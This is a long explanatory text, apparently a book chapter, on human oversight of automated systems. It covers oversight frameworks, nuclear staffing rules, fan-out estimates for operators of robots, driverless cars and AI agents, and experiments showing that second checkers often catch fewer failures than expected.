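Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight according to what the overseer can change. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It separates the *task layer*, where people and an AI system do the work, from three layers of oversight:

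- **Real-time oversight** catches individual outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over many cases. An overseer at this layer can retrain or redesign the AI system, or change the task, the staff or the organisation around it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining.

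These layers are roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who uses the AI system is part of the task layer, does real-time oversight when overriding the system, and may also report a pattern of errors to the systemic layer.

The framework includes a template for documenting a particular workplace. Users first describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation. For each relevant layer of oversight, they then record its purpose, its technology, who carries it out and what authority those people have. Finally, they describe how those people monitor the work, assess risk, decide and intervene. The template can be useful before anything goes wrong, because a blank or contradictory entry may show that no one is clearly responsible for a decision.

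#### Air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control case involves teams of controllers, each in charge of one sector of airspace. AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict the paths of aircraft, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. The advice can be wrong in ways that only a controller would notice. For example, a recommendation may solve one conflict and create another. Nobody can stop the process to investigate, because the aircraft are in flight.

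Controllers and supervisors share the real-time oversight:

| | Controller | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Conflict alerts and predicted paths in one sector and at its borders, compared with other sources such as flight strips (records of each flight) | Traffic across several sectors, how well the tools are working, and each controller's workload |
| May override | Any AI recommendation for the sector, by rejecting or changing it | AI recommendations as well |
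| May also | Ask others to verify the advice, switch off particular AI functions for a time and work by hand, or call technical support | Split or merge sectors, move work between controllers, and turn systems on or off |

The last row contains an overlap. One entry in the completed template lets both controllers and supervisors disable any malfunctioning system. Another leaves decisions about turning systems on and off to supervisors, although controllers may temporarily disable particular functions. A sensible reading is that a controller can stop using a function in their own sector and a supervisor can switch it off for everyone, but the template doesn't make this distinction. The distinction matters because a controller in the next sector may be planning handovers with the same tool. Gaube and colleagues themselves list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as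 a risk.

Supervisors also belong to the systemic layer. Along with other experienced controllers, they test the AI tools, look for errors that recur across sectors and decide when controllers should use the tools. Safety engineers trace the causes of these errors, and developers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected. Reviews of longer trends might happen weekly or monthly. Compliance officers and auditors, who work separately from the people who manage traffic, can demand evidence and suspend a system or a person.

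The manager has no separate layer. Setting staffing levels or changing a procedure fits best under systemic oversight, which includes changes to the people and the organisation, but the completed template has much more about engineers and developers than about whoever decides how many controllers come to work. This is a serious gap for anyone using it to study supervision, because a supervisor can split a sector only if a manager has provided a controller to take the second half.

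#### Hiring

In the hiring case, applicants record video interviews, and an AI system transcribes them and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The operator is a hiring manager, who uses the scores to decide whom to invite but can ignore them. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

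Filling in the template revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, with two designated overseers each leaving a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the organisation needed clearer roles and accountability. They don't identify the two overseers, and the completed template lists three kinds. The hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. Everyone is told to act at their own discretion. The technician and the compliance officers seem the most likely to wait for each other, because both can stop the AI system.

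The hiring manager is supposed to check whether the AI system is suitable for each applicant, but is also responsible for hiring quickly. The template lists the limited time for real-time oversight as a risk. In terms of the matching rule, the manager has the responsibility and the authority, but perhaps not the time.

These cases are only modest evidence for the framework. Co-authors with relevant expertise filled in the templates for hiring, air traffic control, medical diagnosis and automated insulin delivery. They showed that informed people can use the templates to find problems, but they did not compare them with another method or test whether organisations that use them prevent more harm.

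### The nuclear control room

Federal rules settle much of the division at US nuclear plants, leaving less of it to the employer. A *reactor operator* is licensed to handle the controls, the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power. A *senior operator* may also direct other operators. The *shift supervisor* has a senior operator's licence and commands the shift. Candidates must pass examinations to get a licence, so they show their ability before they get authority, much as the matching rule recommends.

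The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that operators need reliable information as well as a licence. The operators had the authority to reduce the reactor's emergency cooling, but their instruments misled them about whether they should. A relief valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

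After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, required plants to add a *shift technical advisor*, someone with a technical education who helps the shift supervisor understand what the plant is doing, especially when events don't match the procedures. The advisor has no authority to command, which is consistent with the matching rule because the rule allows ability to exceed authority. Because the advisor isn't running the plant, they can also consider whether the crew has misunderstood the problem. But the supervisor can ignore the advice. The NRC later let plants combine the advisor's role with a senior operator's, which gives the advisor authority but also other work to do during an emergency.

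According to the NRC, a 1983 rule also set a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators for every shift. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two of each. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. A fixed minimum is easy to enforce and keeps managers from understaffing a shift to save money. But it suits the kind of plant regulators wrote it for, and in its guidance on exemptions the NRC expects advanced automation and new reactor designs to change the roles and size of crews.

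The NRC published new licensing rules, Part 53, on March 30, 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). Part 53 divides plants into two classes (online federal code, eCFR, *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*). Broadly, a *self-reliant-mitigation* plant is designed to keep an accident under control without any action by its operators. Every other plant is *interaction-dependent*.

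| | 1983 rule | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the controls | Operators and senior operators | Operators and senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| Who directs them | Senior operators | Senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| How many per shift | A fixed minimum | As many as the plant's approved plan requires | As many as the plant's approved plan requires |

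In the self-reliant class, the same licence lets its holder operate the controls and direct others who do, and the law no longer requires a separate grade of supervisor. Somebody must always be responsible for the plant, but the plant decides in its own staffing plan who leads the shift. This seems reasonable if the reactor can stay safe without help from its crew. But a mistaken judgement about the design would weaken the protection that both the design and the crew provide, because the plant would have relied on the same judgement when it simplified its staffing.

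Under *§ 53.730 Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the company proposes the staffing plan and the NRC approves it. For an interaction-dependent plant, the company must support its staffing numbers with analyses of the crew's tasks. It must also specify which safety functions belong to people, which to automation and which to the physical design, so it settles much of the operator's job before hiring any operators. The company need not provide a separate technical advisor, but the plan must explain how someone with engineering expertise will be available to the shift in all conditions. At both kinds of plant, licensed operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from where they are working. The plant must also have direct indications of whether relief valves are open or closed, which the crew at Three Mile Island lacked.

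The rules may change further, because in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would apply to existing plants and new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Levels of decision are not ranks

In 1994, the safety researcher Andrew Hale and his colleagues objected to matching each type of decision to a rank, which all of these schemes make it tempting to do. As the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Methods of Safety Decision Making* (2011) explains, they distinguish three levels of safety decision. At the *execution* level, people deal with hazards directly and correct departures from the agreed way of working. At the *planning* level, they create or change procedures and responsibilities. At the *structure* level, they judge whether the whole system for managing safety still works. People move up a level when the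 one below no longer gives acceptable results.

These levels resemble the operator, supervisor and manager, but Hale and colleagues insist that they are kinds of feedback, not grades of staff. So a controller is planning when they help rewrite a bad procedure, and a supervisor is executing when they take over a radio position. Fermilab's crew chief does both kinds of work in one shift, overseeing the operators and assigning their tasks while doing many of the same tasks with the same software.

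The objection is convincing. If only managers may question a procedure, the people who first see it fail can do little except follow it or quietly break it. Organisations should therefore assign decisions one by one, and say who may start a review of a rule as well as who may approve a new one. Ranks are still useful, because naming a function such as "planning" doesn't identify who decides, and in an emergency everyone needs to know whose decision counts.

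The nuclear rules specify in advance who on a shift can approve an emergency departure from the conditions of a plant's licence. Changing those conditions is normally a slow process for the company and the regulator. But under the eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may depart from them in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no adequate permitted action is apparent. A senior operator, or a generally licensed operator at a self-reliant plant, must approve the departure before anyone acts on it.

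## How many operators or machines can one person oversee?

However decisions are divided, the people who make them need enough time and attention. That depends on their *span of control*, the number of people or machines they oversee. Automated systems have two such spans, machines per operator and operators per supervisor. An operator with too many machines falls behind on requests for help, while a supervisor with too many operators may seem to be keeping up but sees very little of what each one does.

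### Machines per operator

In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one operator can handle. It uses two measurements. *Neglect time*, *N*, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. *Interaction time*, *I*, is how long the operator then needs to set it right.

Suppose a delivery robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While it works, the operator can help 10/2 = 5 other robots. Adding the original robot gives:

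fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1 = 10/2 + 1 = 6

With six robots the operator has no spare time at all, and the robots must take turns perfectly. Real robots often need help at the same moment, so some of them wait. Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues later added the average waiting time, *W*:

fan-out = *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1

This is more a penalty for waiting than a strict derivation, because the operator is busy with other robots during the wait. *W* also grows with the number of robots, so the analyst has to try several fleet sizes to find the largest one the formula still supports.

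If four robots send requests at random, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average wait of 1.3 minutes. With that wait, the formula gives a limit of 4.03 robots, just enough for four. With five robots, the average wait rises to 2 minutes and the limit falls to 3.5. Requests can also arrive together, for example when a blackout stops every traffic light in the area. Three robots would then wait 0, 2 and 4 minutes, an average of 2, so the limit is again 3.5. Four would wait 3 minutes on average, which lowers the limit to 3.

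| How requests arrive | Average wait | Robots one operator can handle |
|---|---|---|
| In perfect turns | None | 6 |
| At random | 1.3 minutes | 4 |
| All at once | 2 minutes | 3 |

An average doesn't show the longest wait. If a manager uses the simple formula to assign six robots to one person and a blackout stops them all, the last robot waits 10 minutes. That delay hardly matters for a robot parked on the pavement, but it would be far too long for an overheating reactor. Managers therefore need to know what a machine does while it waits before they decide how many to assign.

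Fan-out also measures how busy an operator is, not how good their decisions are. Halving the interaction time raises the simple estimate from 6 robots to 11, even if the operator saved that time by not looking at the camera. And neglect time is hard to measure when a machine can go wrong without any sign.

Adding a second operator doesn't necessarily double the number of machines a team can oversee. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 14 pairs of students direct eight robots in building a simple structure. Eight is near the limit they cite for how many things one person can keep track of, which is seven, give or take two. In one arrangement, the first student could only have the robots carry objects to the site, and the second could only steer robots to put the objects in place. The student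 who handled carrying interacted with the system significantly less and lost touch with the task. When both students could do anything, the difference between them was no longer significant. However, this arrangement also gave each student more kinds of control, so the experiment can't show whether the roles or the controls made the difference.

### Operators per supervisor

Operators ask their supervisor for help too, and fan-out describes that part of the job reasonably well. But the Washington controller never asked for a second person, so a supervisor also has to look for problems that operators don't raise.

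Uber's test-vehicle programme had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. If each operator works an eight-hour shift, 16 operators work 128 hours in total. A supervisor who spends an hour reviewing video at four times normal speed sees four of those hours, about 3%, or 15 minutes of each operator's shift. Reviewing everything at that speed would take 32 hours, which is full-time work for four supervisors.

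Three percent sounds hopeless, but a bad habit gives the supervisor many chances to notice it. Let *r* be the share of the work that the supervisor reviews, chosen at random. Let *v* be the chance that the supervisor recognises a lapse when it is on the screen, and *n* the number of times the lapse occurs. The supervisor catches any one occurrence with probability *rv* and misses it with probability 1 − *rv*. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing every occurrence is (1 − *rv*)ⁿ, so the probability of catching at least one is:

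1 − (1 − *rv*)ⁿ

With *r* at 4/128 and *v* at 80%, the results are:

| Times the lapse occurs | Chance of catching it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 28 | 51% |
| 91 | 90% |

If an operator looks at a phone once a shift, the supervisor would therefore need more than five working weeks to have a better-than-even chance of seeing it, and about 18 weeks to have a 90% chance. Random review can eventually find habits, but it offers almost no protection against a lapse that causes an accident the first time it happens.

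Faster playback increases *r* but probably reduces *v*. At four times normal speed, a two-second glance at a phone lasts only half a second on the screen. That speed is still worthwhile unless it cuts *v* to less than a quarter of its former value. It is worse if the supervisor doesn't regard the behaviour as a lapse, because *v* is then zero and the supervisor will never catch it, however often it happens. Operators who know when the supervisor will be watching can also behave well only then.

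The supervisor could instead use software to flag suspicious moments, such as hard braking. This finds lapses with visible consequences sooner, but it misses an inattentive operator whose machine performed well without help.

### Adding another level

A manager can give each supervisor fewer operators by hiring more supervisors, but someone then has to oversee the supervisors, which adds levels to the hierarchy. In 1967 the American economist Oliver Williamson modelled the effect of these extra levels. His model assumes that everyone above the bottom level has the same number of subordinates, *s*, and that only a fraction α of the effort at each level serves the aims of the level above, because people misunderstand instructions, send incomplete reports and pursue goals of their own. At *k* levels below the top, a fraction α^*k* of the effort serves the aims set at the top.

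Williamson used an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett to illustrate how quickly small losses add up. Eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last copy showed a cat.

Suppose an organisation has 256 operators and α is 0.9:

| | 16 subordinates each | 4 subordinates each |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the top to the operators | 2 | 4 |
| People above the operators | 17 | 85 |
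| Effort that serves the top's aims | 0.9² = 81% | 0.9⁴ = 66% |

On these numbers, the narrower span needs five times as many people above the operators and still loses more control. But Williamson held α constant, and organisations usually narrow a span to raise α. With 4 operators instead of 16, the supervisor's hour of video covers 12.5% of the work. The narrower span would match the wider one on control if α rose to about 0.95. That seems achievable, but the organisation would still have to pay for the extra people. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, also economists, showed in 1978 that whether such losses limit an organisation's size depends on how supervisors check their workers.

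The model also treats every departure from the aims of the people at the top as a loss. That makes sense for output but less so for safety, because an operator who ignores a dangerous order makes the system safer.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless car companies employ remote operators to advise cars in confusing situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. This is about 43 vehicles per operator, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. When a car sends a question, an available operator answers it and then returns to a pool to wait for the next question from any car. Operators don't watch the cars continuously. The car continues to drive itself and may reject the advice.

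To judge this ratio with the fan-out formula, an outsider would need to know how many cars are driving, how long each runs between questions, and how long an operator spends on each question. If all 3,000 cars were driving and each question took an operator 30 seconds, 43 cars per operator would be possible only if each car ran for an average of at least 21 minutes between questions, even if no car had to wait for an operator. The true interval could be shorter if fewer cars were driving or the questions took less time.

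Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their vehicles need help. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In its letter to the senator, Waymo called the frequency a trade secret and also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles. It argued that the raw number of requests means little because the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. This is a reasonable point about how well the car drives, but it is less convincing about staffing, because an operator may already have started on a question when the car resolves it.

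In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share was about 6%, a drop Motional attributes to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much the total workload fell.

Some companies described arrangements that affect how many cars an operator can handle. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more operators or moves sessions to another centre, which directly limits the damage from simultaneous requests. Tesla lets operators drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. An operator driving one car can hardly attend to another, so their fan-out drops to one until they finish.

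Markey's office gave more attention to *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator. The companies reported average one-way latencies of 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Such delays matter a great deal for remote driving, but they matter less for advice than the time a person takes to become free, understand the scene and reply. Waymo put that time at "a matter of seconds" on average, including latency.

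The companies' letters are more informative about what supervisors do:

| Company | Supervision of remote operators |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | Managers assess operators before each shift, observe live work and review data on past sessions |
| Motional | Supervisors work on site and handle problems that operators escalate |
| Tesla | Team leads audit randomly chosen requests for help and can approve extra breaks |
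| Waymo | Supervisors at outside vendors support overseas operators in real time, and team leads coach operators monthly using a sample of past cases |
| Zoox | Supervisors monitor performance in real time and give immediate feedback |

May Mobility, Motional, Tesla and Waymo did not say how many operators each supervisor has, so an outsider can't estimate *r*, the share of operators' work that supervisors review. That share also depends on shift length. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, so 16 of them would produce 192 operator-hours, and a supervisor who spent an hour watching video at four times normal speed would review about 2% of that.

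Waymo judges its operators by correctness and handling time. Software can time every session, but a person usually has to review an answer to know whether it was correct. If team leads check only a small sample, operators may learn that only their speed is always measured.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a mistaken remote instruction in Austin, Texas. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote operator in Novi, Michigan. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

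Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason for doubt. It is a good one, because a car that needs help interpreting a bus's signals is poorly equipped to recognise a wrong answer. The office also asked whether the operator had a US driver's licence. Waymo requires only a local licence from its operators in the Philippines, about half the total, but this operator was in Michigan.

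The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause. Its preliminary account does not cover how many questions the operator was handling or who was supervising, so the incident is not evidence that Waymo had too few people on duty. But a supervisor would have had almost no time to step in, as in the last seconds before the Washington collision.

Correcting one operator would not have solved the wider problem either. The Austin school district reported multiple incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped buses, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Yet most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator,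 began investigating whether the update was adequate. As with the complaints about the Dutch welfare tool, someone has to compare the incidents to learn whether the software, the wording of the question or the operators' training is at fault.

### People directing AI agents

Office workers increasingly direct AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code with only occasional help. A person directing several agents is in the same position as an operator running several machines, and must divide their attention among the agents' requests.

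Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied this among its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It concludes that human attention had become the bottleneck.

Accounts of the study's waiting-time figure differ. Fortin (2026) writes in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* that agents spent about 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of session delays came from waiting for people, which is a weaker claim. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein also understood the study to show that agents wait longer than they work, which fits Fortin's version better.

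An idle coding agent usually does no harm, although under the fan-out formula so much waiting would mean that employees were running too many agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent is also safer than one whose operator has approved so many requests that they no longer read them. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who are as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger, and the greater danger is that an urgent request waits behind trivial ones.

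The volume of output is a bigger obstacle to oversight. Hochstein estimates that reading everything one person's agents produce in a week would take 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for 20 hours a week would get through less than 5% of the output, not much better than the supervisor with the video. Someone overseeing eight such engineers would have 3,392 hours of reading a week. These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute, and tests can check some code without anyone reading it, but no plausible adjustment would make full review possible.

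Anthropic's employees have responded by spending more time on "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents and building tools to monitor them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian, puts the share at about 22%, more than double that of a year earlier. It is safer to treat this as a share of employees' work with Claude, because Anthropic estimated it from summaries of chats, although Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of their time. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

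Some employees also have agents sort other agents' requests or review their work. This gives the person less to read but adds a level to the hierarchy, where Williamson's losses could also apply. If a reviewing agent leaves out a tenth of the important problems, and a second agent summarising the review leaves out a tenth of the remainder, the person at the top learns of 81% of the important problems.

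The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the agents it studied. The study appeared shortly before a possible stock market listing, and researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its framing and the motives behind it. Anthropic's staff may also be unusually keen users of its product, so other companies might have fewer agents per person.

A small experiment suggests that the number of agents one person can direct depends partly on their tools. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for programmers who run several coding agents at once. The interface helps them plan interdependent tasks, records each agent's work and shows which agent needs attention. Its designers interviewed 14 people and then tested it with 16. With it, participants ran more agents at once, completed more tasks and spent less effort keeping track of them. But they did not feel significantly more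 in control, and some felt they knew the code less well because the tool now did the tracking. Those programmers may be less prepared to take over from an agent.

A count of agents running at once also omits much of the work of overseeing them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing coding agents while configuring them and planning the task, and continue until they have verified the result. If an agent works alone for an hour and a developer spends 10 minutes answering its questions, the simple fan-out estimate is 60/10 + 1 = 7 agents. If the developer also spends 10 minutes planning and 20 minutes checking the result, the interaction time is 40 minutes and the estimate falls to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5.

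## Does a second person checking catch more failures?

When one checker misses too many failures, the usual remedy is to add another. Hospitals have two nurses check a dose, airlines put two pilots in the cockpit, and a supervisor who reviews an operator's decisions is also a second checker. Suppose two people each miss 20% of failures, and whether one misses a failure doesn't affect whether the other does. Together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of failures. In general, *n* independent checkers who each miss a share *m* of failures together miss *m*ⁿ.

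But real checkers often miss the same failures. Suppose a faulty sensor hides 10% of failures from everyone, and each checker misses another 11% of the rest, so each still misses about 20% overall. The pair now misses about 11%, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent. For two equally skilled people who find the same failures difficult, the pair's miss rate is *m*² plus the variance of the miss rate from one failure to another, so a second person adds less when some failures are much harder to catch than others.

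People may also put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which is called *social loafing*. If sharing lowers each person's detection rate to *q*, the pair catches 1 − (1 − *q*)² of failures. If a lone checker catches 80%, a pair still catches more as long as *q* stays above about 55%.

Adding people to a crew can make it less reliable if everyone loafs more as a result. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but large enough crews do worse than one person. For example, if one person working alone catches 80% of failures and each added colleague lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people together catch about 88%,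 four catch 82% and five catch 67%.

### Watching the same automation

In her NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes testing 144 students in a simple flight simulator, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. In each pair, the "pilot" worked the controls while the "co-pilot" helped to monitor and did multiplication problems.

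On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had each missed events independently at the first rate, both would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

Skitka did not measure how often anyone looked at the gauges, so we can't tell whether loafing explains her results. The co-pilot was also busy with arithmetic and had to persuade the pilot to act, because only the pilot could press the buttons.

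Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured effort directly in a simulated chemical plant control room, where participants ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated process. Participants had to click on the raw data behind an automated decision to check it, so the researchers could count the checks.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave this task to 36 people, nearly all of them students. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner shared the monitoring and that only the team's result counted. Over 144 decisions, people working alone made 112 full checks on average and people sharing the task made 85. When the researchers combined the records of two partners, at least one had checked 125 of the decisions, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

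Under the formula for independent checkers, two people who each checked 112 decisions at random would together cover about 137, while two who each checked 85 would cover about 119. The pairs covered slightly more than 119, so the loss came from each person checking less, not from partners checking the same decisions. During the 48-minute session, people working alone checked slightly more over time and people sharing the task checked slightly less, so the gap between them widened.

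The automation in that experiment never failed, so fewer checks did no harm. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist in the Berlin group, included failures in two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's.

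This result is surprisingly bad for the pairs. If the two checkers miss failures independently, a 25% drop in each person's detection rate cancels the pair's advantage only when a lone checker finds about 89% of failures. If a lone checker finds fewer, the pair should still do better, though a small experiment may not detect the difference.

### Expecting to answer for the result

Another group in Cymek's 2018 experiments shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much, and found about as many failures, as people working alone, and their pairs did outperform individuals. The feedback would come only after the task, so it could not have taught them to do it better, and expecting to be assessed was enough to keep them working. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had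 found a similar effect with 46 participants, although expected feedback reduced the loafing without eliminating it.

Accountability can also help people who work alone. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the automated aid. It therefore matters what people have to answer for, and a supervisor who asks only about speed shouldn't expect more careful checking.

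The effect was weaker in pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights, and telling some of them that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, in which case telling them would add little.

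In Skitka's study of crews, neither telling them that they must verify the aid's recommendations nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced errors. Explaining the typical errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that crews followed from 3.84 of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

### Checking after someone else

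Supervisors often review work that an operator has already finished. The second checker may work *blind*, without seeing the first checker's findings, or may see them before starting.

Cymek and Manzey compared these arrangements in 2022, again in a simulated chemical plant. Neither checker reduced their effort when the second worked without seeing the first's findings. Second checkers who could see the findings of a very reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects, but pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

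Those participants were doing three tasks at once, so *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) repeated the comparison with a single task. People searched 320 images for a rare letter E hidden in visual noise, much as a radiologist searches a mammogram for a tumour. Each image was blurred except under a small window that the participant moved, which let the study record where and for how long each person searched.

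The blind version had 60 participants. People working alone found 40% of the targets. People who thought they were in pairs found somewhat more individually, about 50% in the first position and 46% in the second. Together, the pairs found 71%, very close to the 73% expected from two independent checkers with those rates and above the 65% expected at the solo rate. The computers weren't really connected, and Cymek combined the pairs' scores afterwards, so the pairing could affect people only through their belief that they had a partner.

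In the other version, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, although nine targets remained. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. Pairs found 67% of the nine unmarked targets, and individuals found 36%.

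So people who see a partner's findings don't always loaf enough to make the second check worthless. But this test favored the pairs, because the second inspector saw scripted marks, not the marks made by the person whose score Cymek combined with theirs. In a real pair, one person's mistaken "all clear" could influence the other directly.

A machine can also be the first inspector. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half believed that a robotic arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

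Both groups searched almost the whole of each board, took about the same time and said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that participants with the robot were looking without really seeing. If so, a supervisor can't tell whether someone is checking properly from how long they spend or what they open on the screen. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on five defects, and the difference would not be significant under a stricter two-sided test.

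In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues' *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the odds that radiologists would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from an AI system as when it came from another radiologist. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either the AI or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas. In half the cases, they knew which it was. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not.

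That may mean they examined the AI's work more critically, but its mistakes may also have been easier to recognise, since many were false alarms about harmless calcium deposits. Final decisions were still less accurate after the AI (80.8%) than after a radiologist (85.0%), because the AI had raised so many false alarms.

The second reader in this study could overrule the first, whereas the usual calculation counts a failure as caught if either person finds it. Second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reading had missed, but wrongly dismissed 13 of the 316 it had found, a net gain of only seven. The AI had marked all 13. A supervisor who can overrule an operator can lose correct findings in the same way.

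### Double checks by nurses

The checkers in the student experiments were new to the work, but *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested 82 working nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 simulated two-hour sessions, pairs of nurses gave medicines with planted errors, such as a wrong dose. Sometimes one nurse checked, and sometimes both checked separately. The middle column below shows what the independence formula predicts from the single-checking results.

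| Experience | One nurse | Two nurses, if independent | Two nurses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 89% | 78% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 86% | 83% |
| Less than five years | 73% | 93% | 67% |

Experienced nurses got most of the predicted benefit, but early-career nurses got none, and their apparent decline was not statistically significant. They detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests they relied on the colleague who would check next. The second check also added about five minutes per set of medicines. The researchers concluded that double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule and that improving individual nurses' checking might be a better use of resources.

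Independent checks seem to work better than joint ones. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Those who checked separately were more accurate than those who checked together.

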